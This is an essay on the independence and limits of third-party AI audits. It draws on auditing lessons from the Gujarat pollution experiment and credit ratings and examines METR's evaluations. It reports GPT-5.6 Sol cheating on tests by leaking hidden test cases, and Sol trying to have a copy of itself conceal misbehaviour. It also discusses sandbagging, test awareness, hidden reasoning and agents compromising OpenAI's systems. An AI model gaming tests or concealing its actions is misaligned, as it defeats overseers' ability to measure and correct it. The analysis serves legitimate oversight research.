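To calculate accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how much those readings vary, so that they could average scores across pollutants. For example, if an auditor reported 140 units, the college found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −1. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000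 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported particulate air pollution above the legal limit at 7 percent of these factories, while the colleges found it at 59 percent. Auditors had put 73 percent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that complied without looking suspiciously good.

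Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due to more honest auditors joining the scheme.

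Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the factories with the new system. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. Factories had reason to fear the board, which had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the board had ignored them.

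The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent readings if nobody checked them. Rechecks would be weak if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor assigned at random still couldn't afford to do the job if the fee was less than it cost. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped on their own, but it is weaker because it doesn't come from random assignment.

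They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries. For AI, the rechecks would be the hardest part to copy. A second laboratory can repeat a capability evaluation if the developer keeps the same version of the model available, but two competent testers may get different scores because one tried harder to bring out the model's abilities. Whether a safeguard is adequate is partly a matter of judgment, so a bonus for agreeing with the rechecker could reward auditors for guessing the rechecker's opinion.

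Random assignment would also be harder with so few testers. Gujarat's auditors could all measure the same pollutants, but a lottery among AI testers could send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. A regulator would need to draw from a separate list for each specialty, and some lists might contain only one or two names.

### Credit ratings and licensed competition

The rating agencies that misjudged mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis show what can happen when clients choose between licensed competitors. Banks combined many loans into packages and paid an agency to rate the safety of each package. If the agency wouldn't give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that an agency had little reason to resist because it would have lost market share immediately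 by refusing the business, while any penalty would come about a decade later and be too small to threaten its survival.

Studies of credit ratings support this account. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the first agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found, also in 2011, that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt packages more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The agency evidently had staff who could rate more accurately, so a lack of skill can't fully explain the errors.

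Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects the same from independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO that did more than the government required would be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so developers would avoid it. He doubts that the developers' customers would demand stricter verification. Someone buying a building wants it to resist fire, but a company buying an AI system may prefer one with fewer restrictions, because other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

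Supporters of licensed competition have a partial answer. Freedman, the head of Fathom, wants the government to set safety outcomes and private verifiers to decide how to test for them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system. Verifiers would compete to develop better and cheaper tests, and the government could revoke the license of any verifier that failed to achieve the required outcomes. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers penalize developers.

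But the government had certified the rating agencies too. The threat of losing a license works only if the regulator can detect a lenient verifier before a disaster. The regular reports that the FRONTIER Act requires from IVOs would help but would not be enough, since Gujarat's auditors also reported directly to the regulator. The regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself or pay someone else to. It might also hesitate to close one of only two or three qualified IVOs, as governments have hesitated to destroy large accounting firms.

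Randomly assigning verifiers would stop developers from shopping for a favorable verdict, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests he may overstate the conflict. Auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could still earn more by being more accurate. A regulator could give more assignments to AI testers whose results held up when rechecked. That would reward better tests without letting developers choose their testers, but it would only work for results that someone can check.

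### What each remedy fixes

A tester that refuses payment from developers, as METR does for its risk assessments, doesn't have to fear losing a contract. It still needs access and computing credits, however, and few organizations can raise enough from donors to work without developers' payments. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

They propose that developers instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they used in 2025. The upper figure is more than twice the estimated yearly cost of permanent teams at eight developers, so the companies could afford it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also favors a pool,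 funded by governments as well as companies. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio, although it pays Accenture directly.

A pool prevents a developer from rewarding a particular tester, but if the contributing companies chose the pool's board, they could collectively favor undemanding testers. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. They would also rotate assessors after a set period. But false reporting was common in Gujarat even though firms were limited to three years in a row at the same factory, so rotation can't do much on its own.

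Insurers and regulators could also pay testers. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising because they have a financial interest in knowing the true risk, although that interest may not extend to losses above the policy limit. The paper doesn't recommend any payment model yet, because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

A simpler change would have the developer pay for the test but not choose the tester. MINT Research reports a suggested rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". A regulator could assign the tester, set the fee in advance and collect the money from the developer. This would address both developers shopping for a favourable tester and testers hoping to win repeat work by satisfying the developer. However, the regulator would need to know which testers are competent and be able to resist political pressure. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they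 knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so there are few examples to follow.

Assigning auditors to developers would also require a legal right of entry. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor but lets each developer choose which one, so the requirement doesn't help a good auditor who loses the contract. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal duties can prevent companies from staging tests merely to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies often do the minimum when an assessment is compulsory, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both effects can occur together. A developer that would never have admitted a tester may let one in but offer little help, while one that used to cooperate willingly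 may leave dealing with testers to its lawyers.

Disclosure is much easier to introduce. Brundage and colleagues want testers to reveal their financial relationships, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum information that evaluators should report. A reader who knows that a firm earns half its income from one developer can take that into account. But disclosure doesn't make the firm less dependent on that developer, and readers may not know how much to discount its conclusions. In rare cases a conflict may be serious enough that only replacing the tester will help.

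Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These would prevent someone from assessing a former team immediately after leaving it. They wouldn't help if the person still held shares in the developer, so a former employee would need to sell them or stay out of the assessment. Long cooling-off periods could exclude many of the few people who know how frontier models are trained.

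More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter that asks developers to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. If one group softened a finding, another might still publish it, and a developer couldn't silence criticism by ending one relationship. However, all the groups might soften their findings because each would want to be admitted again, and two full assessments would cost about twice as much as one.

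| Remedy | What it addresses | What remains | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment | Fees and contract renewals | Access, computing credits, reliance on donors | METR's practice |
| Pooled funding | A developer's financial hold over one tester | Control of the pool, access | Koivula and Tlaie; Siegel-Singh; Anthropic |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient tester | Weak regulators, too few specialists | The Gujarat experiment, as part of a package |
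| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of conflicts | The conflicts themselves | Brundage and colleagues; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Cooling-off periods | Immediate moves between the two sides | Shares, friendships, loss of skilled staff | Brundage and colleagues |
| Several testers per developer | Reliance on one tester's honesty | Shared fear of losing access, higher costs | Letter from researchers and evaluators |

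### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, so the dispute about its independence concerns other conflicts. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable organization. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) describes criticism of METR's ties to large AI companies and mentions David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, in connection with it.

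Some of those ties are personal. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics can reasonably ask whether such people will judge former colleagues strictly. But a tester with no staff from the industry might not know which records to request or which explanations to doubt.

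METR also began as a research partner of the developers rather than a watchdog. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations and that it did not need to become an auditor to succeed. It has since taken on work much closer to auditing. METR's *Updates* lists three times as many such projects at Anthropic as at OpenAI between March and early November 2026. That could mean METR and Anthropic have grown too close, but Anthropic also publishes risk reports for METR to review, which creates more work.

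The most widely read accusation concerns donors. On the Monday after Amodei's proposal, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, philanthropic organizations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it and cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. That stake would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

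Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that the couple gets no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organization. These replies answer the suggestion of personal profit better than that of institutional interest, since a foundation that owns Anthropic shares can give away more if their value rises. But Bass's argument is about where the money comes from. To show that this money affected METR's work, he would also need evidence that a donor influenced a finding or that METR softened one to please a donor.

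METR refuses fees from the companies it evaluates, and Infobae reports that it also rejects donations from their employees. It does accept access and computing tokens from the companies, and it discloses this support. According to Clubic, METR's embedded team at Anthropic works separately from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects, and those researchers can't see the team's work. This protects confidential information and may keep the other projects from influencing the assessment, but METR still has an interest in preserving both relationships with Anthropic.

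METR's published work contains some evidence of both caution and independence. METR (2026) reviewed versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 from February and March. It published both reviews, described how the versions differed, and promised an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see some of what changed during the process, which would be difficult from a final verdict alone.

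In its Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four participating companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's comment below the report, METR also acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently and that it held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. Comparisons might have made companies less willing to take part, but regulators and customers would have found them useful. METR charges no fee, yet it made much the same compromise that Bauer-Kahan's evaluators described.

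Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic invited METR, and no law would require it to do so again.

METR's donors give it some protection against that pressure, because it could lose access to Anthropic and still pay its staff. But donors who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may be more eager to fund a tester that keeps finding danger than one that keeps finding none. Infobae lists Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among METR's funders, along with organizations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. Such a preference would bias METR toward alarming results, the opposite of what critics of its ties to Anthropic fear. Money from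 several donors with different views would reduce this risk, as would multi-year grants that a donor can't withdraw because of a particular finding.

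## How much can an outside test show?

A fully independent tester can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees too little or uses a faulty test. Proving that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. The reliability of a reassuring result depends on what the tester could examine, how hard it tried and whether the model behaved normally during the test. It often depends on the developer's honesty too, because even the most thorough assessments so far have accepted many of the developers' statements without checking them.

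### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send a model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as training data, documents and the company's own test results.

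A tester who has only the public product can't confirm that a model would not substantially help someone make a biological weapon, even if every attack fails, because nobody can try every possible query. Casper and colleagues note that ordinary test sets miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior). The tester also can't tell why the attacks failed. The model may lack the information, the developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply.

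Testing a version without safeguards helps show whether the model failed the virology questions because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards blocked the answers. If this version also fails, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and the quality of the filters matters less. If it answers the questions, safety depends on the refusals and filters, and on nobody stealing the model. But a thief could also retrain the model on biology papers, and the tester has to do the same to find out what that would achieve.

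The model's reasoning text can reveal that it copied an answer or suspected a test. Such text is strong evidence, but its absence is weaker evidence that the model did neither, because a model can make a simple decision without writing it down. Training can also teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. A tester therefore needs to know whether the developer ever penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and can learn this only from the training records or the staff.

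Access to a model's internals makes attacks more efficient. Gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, let a program search for a successful attack instead of guessing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also describes methods for studying how a model works. Sparse autoencoders break the activity inside a model into features that people can interpret, and other methods strengthen or erase a concept to see how the model's behavior changes. In principle, a tester could erase the concept of being tested and see whether the model behaved worse. But Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work, so this evidence is incomplete. Testers with access to the training data can also make a simpler check of whether it included the test questions.

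Company documents and staff can reveal dangers outside the tested model. They can show whether employees use a more capable version, whether managers saw the test results before the launch, and whether daily practice matches written policy. However, the company wrote the documents and usually chooses which ones to share, so a tester who only reads them is relying on the company's account of itself.

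### Is it enough to query a model from outside?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. The result depends partly on which queries the tester thinks to try. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, a model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

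Google claimed, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests. They show how a system would behave in practice, work on models of any design, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when a tester needs more. Its position is compatible with the view that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

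The main objection to deeper access is that it costs more and exposes secrets. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft, tampering and data leaks among the risks of evaluating a model remotely. A partial solution is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluations but considered them unfeasible in March 2025. By October 2026, at least one developer, Anthropic, had METR staff in its offices.

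How much access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. Queries can provide most of the evidence about what an ordinary user could get from the public product, but not about theft or internal use.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues use these differences to define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The dates and costs below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

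| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some documents | Most company statements | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
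| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections of hardware and premises, several independent teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

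At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That report could be true even if a more skillful tester would have found the ability, or if the company had a more dangerous system it didn't mention. The auditor reads the company's policies but can do little to check whether staff follow them.

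Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because the best assessments they knew of at the end of 2025 went no further. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few tested unreleased versions or saw internal documents, but they worked for a limited time and mainly on one system. In some professions, such work wouldn't count as an audit.

AAL-2 replaces some of this trust with direct checks. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and confirms that the model being examined is the one the company has deployed. These checks can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results. The auditor can still miss a secret training run, because it only samples the company's records.

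The embedded teams that arrived at developers in late 2026 resemble AAL-2 in length of engagement and access, but would reach that level only if they also carried out checks like these. The estimated price seems realistic, since Apollo Research's 24 person-months at OpenAI would cost about $930,000 at AVERI's rate.

An auditor at AAL-3 has to detect most deliberate concealment, which is beyond current methods. To rule out large undisclosed training runs, the auditor would need "compute accounting", a reliable record of what the company's chips were doing. Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically challenging. Secure systems can let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far they have worked only on small models outside commercial use. AAL-3 also requires institutional arrangements that are not yet in place. Someone other than the developer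 has to pay the auditor, and an oversight body has to be able to inspect the audit.

At AAL-4, the auditor would assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. The auditor would check chips for tampering, destroying some samples, and rely on logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues consider this level infeasible today and compare it to verifying arms-control treaties. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

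### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

More access doesn't help if testers don't know how to score the results. In June 2026, METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, but still could not produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated too often. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to judge its answer. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

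METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

A simplified example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person 30 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its time horizon is below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 30 hours. If the tester discards the four attempts where the model cheated, it has solved three of six, which puts the horizon at exactly 30 hours.

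None of these methods measures how well Sol would have done without the chance to cheat, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would have failed all of those tasks, while counting it as success assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting range is more than five years of full-time human work.

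According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

Now suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The developer could cite 11.3 hours and claim an exemption, while the regulator could cite 71 or 270 hours from the same test and demand compliance. The regulator could avoid this dispute by deciding how to treat cheating before the test begins, when nobody yet knows which method favors the developer. It could also order a retest on the long tasks after the tester has fixed the flaws the model exploited. Until the developer produced better evidence, the regulator could require the extra security, though this might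 burden a model that turns out to be below the threshold.

The regulator could use the cheating itself as evidence for monitoring Sol more closely when it works as an agent, whatever its time horizon. A model that exploits flaws in a test may also exploit flaws in the software a company uses to restrict it.

METR did assess the risk, and judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. But this judgment relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A regulator that accepted it would be relying partly on the developer's own figures. METR also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

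An imprecise result can still be useful. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the upper end is less than six hours, so under the 40-hour rule the regulator would make the same decision anywhere in that range. Sol's result is harder to use because its possible values fall on both sides of the threshold.

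### Weak elicitation and faulty tests

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability. If that effort is weak, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A determined attacker may write better instructions, add software tools or make many attempts and keep the best. Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do some hour-long software tasks with an elaborate and very expensive setup, such as running it 1,000 times and taking the most common answer.

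Letting a model work longer doesn't always improve its score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests by government institutes on two open models. One of them, Model E, used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) on about 81 percent of its failed attempts at a hard set of tasks, yet doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate. The model had been repeating unproductive steps. A tester can show that a limit is high enough by reporting how the score changes as the limit rises.

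The result also depends on the number of attempts. Model F made ten attempts at each task in an easier set of 79, and it solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others. A tester who tried each of those 45 tasks only once could have recorded either a success or a failure. Someone trying to break into a computer may need to succeed only once, so the average success rate can understate the danger.

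A model sometimes fails a task because the test environment is faulty. Seah and colleagues searched the failed attempts at the easier tasks for signs of faults, such as missing files, and found them in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were.

Even widely used benchmarks can be flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers had used for years to compare models. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder. If the tests for those roughly 82 problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score no more than about 84 percent. The audit also found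 that leading models' training data had included some of the problems, which would raise their scores. These two errors affect scores in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in normal use. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that it is becoming harder to test how models act when they think nobody is watching or controlling them.

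Awareness of a test can also make a model look more dangerous. In another part of the joint exercise, researchers asked an AI agent to create a fake identity and apply for a Social Security number. The agent did so but described the task as an exercise and warned against real-life misuse. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed to recognize a simulation, and they attribute much of this to unrealistic tools.

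Testers can build more realistic environments, but they can't easily confirm that a model has been fooled. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such obvious behavior, because this suggested the company would also detect more serious scheming. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to hide it.

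This seems to mean that any result a developer reports could count against it. METR says a tester needs deep access to the company's internal systems to tell an improved model from one that hides its behavior better. A test shortly before release can't settle the question. Some behavioral tests are still useful, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve a long-term goal beyond the task itself.

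### Would two testers get the same result?

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. One test used grade-school math problems, which have definite answers. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points.

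The teams shared their code and transcripts and found two reasons their scores differed. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American score of 96.4 and the British score of 94.8. The teams might not have found the errors if each had published only its final score.

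The gap was larger on a reading test, and it wasn't due to a mistake. The American team gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave it basic instructions without examples, and it scored 73.3. If a regulator had set the threshold at 80, whether the model passed would have depended on which institute ran the test.

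The exercise that Seah and colleagues describe was larger, with institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. Part of it measured how often AI judges agreed with human reviewers about whether an agent had acted safely. The better judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. In one case, the judges classified a task as harmless even though it instructed the agent to move money from stolen accounts. The reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have reduced disagreement.

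These experiments don't show how often two independent firms would agree about catastrophic risk. The 2024 test used easy academic questions, and the later cybersecurity work mostly studied how settings affected the results. Firms would probably disagree more when judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate than when marking math problems.

The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has published a list of areas of agreement and open questions about automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A NAAIMES (2026) best-practice document includes guidance on tracking results and debugging tests. Shared methods should reduce accidental differences between testers, but they could lead every tester to miss the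 same danger.

### What METR checked at Anthropic, and what it trusted

A reviewer can make a limited assessment more useful by showing which parts it checked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an AAL-1 audit, is a good example. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotaging work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe.

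METR divided Anthropic's case into claims and marked each one on how good its reasoning was and whether its information was adequate. The marks were "sufficient", "non-critical" for a significant problem that didn't change the main conclusion, and "critical" for one that did. METR also stated whether it agreed with each claim. It gave no critical marks and agreed that the overall risk was low.

METR had reservations about some steps in the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR "mostly" agreed, and marked the information as sufficient but the reasoning as non-critical. But it thought the model might pursue a simple harmful aim, or recognize a test, without writing anything about it. METR also wanted a better explanation of how hard it would be for the model to poison its successors' training data.

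The evidence behind these marks varied in strength. METR could check some things directly. It compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had flagged every redaction. It had also measured the models' time horizons in earlier work.

For other points, METR relied on a questionnaire that it calls an assurance checklist. In it, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR then sought to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare the two accounts. It had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, but one employee can't confirm much about a company with many research teams.

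METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much "effective compute" went into training Opus 4 compared with earlier models, so it had to accept them. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. The estimates helped show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

METR's follow-up questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic first reported that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have struggled to discover this by querying the model, and it depended on Anthropic to investigate properly and admit the error.

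The final version of METR's review lists three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Some of the reduction came from Anthropic's revisions, so the review also improved the company's report. METR's tables don't show which claims it verified and which it accepted on trust, so readers have to work that out from the text and the appendix. Adding a column for the source of the evidence would help a regulator more than adding another level of agreement.

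### What a usable report must state

A statement that "outside experts found no serious biological risk" is almost useless to a regulator. A usable report would specify which claim the experts tested and which dangers they left out. For instance, METR's work on Sol focused on what the model could do rather than on whether it had harmful aims. A reader who overlooked that could mistake the result for a general finding of safety.

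The report also has to state the model version, its settings and tools, and whether its filters were on. It should say whether the same configuration is available to the public or to company staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a system's risk without changing the model, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model access to a new tool.

The tester should report what material it saw, what it requested but didn't receive, and which conclusions depend on the company's word. Contracts may prevent it from publishing the material itself, but listing the material by category would still help readers judge the result.

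A test report should give the number of testers, the days they worked, the computing budget and the number of attempts at each task. These details are easy to state but often missing. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra but that it received only four, so it reduced the scope of its work. It made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for testing conditions. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A regulator can reasonably give less weight to a negative result from such a short test.

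To show uncertainty, the tester should publish a range instead of a single score, along with the results under every reasonable scoring method. It should also say how many attempts it excluded and why. If it used an AI judge, readers need to know how often people checked the judge's decisions and how often they disagreed.

Finally, the report needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. For a biological test, the rule might require a new assessment if the developer retrains the model, weakens its filters or gives it access to laboratory tools. A finding about how managers make safety decisions could stay valid for six months or a year. A fixed expiry date is useful even if the company changes nothing, because attackers may find better ways to use the same model.

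## What access and publication rights have developers granted?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had given METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff and the right to publish findings without its approval. OpenAI had agreed to narrower projects with four testers and kept more control over whom the testers could interview and what evidence they could publish. Both companies' terms went further than those METR had in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its post on the results.

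### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face was an early trial of deeper access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior.

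OpenAI also chose the period to investigate, June 26 to July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI described both in a public presentation before the report came out, but they fell outside the chosen period. The investigators also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned repairs.

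The day before, METR had published a more ambitious plan for such investigations, in which investigators would trace misbehavior to the training that had reinforced it and check whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was a narrower inquiry.

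The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the team reported that the set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, partly overlapping with the first set. In all, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too.

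The extra visits improved the report. Until the third one, the team had mistaken an agent's name for the name of a phase in the agents' plans. The larger set of transcripts also let the team estimate how much it was missing, because it had a nearly complete record of the main message board for comparison. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

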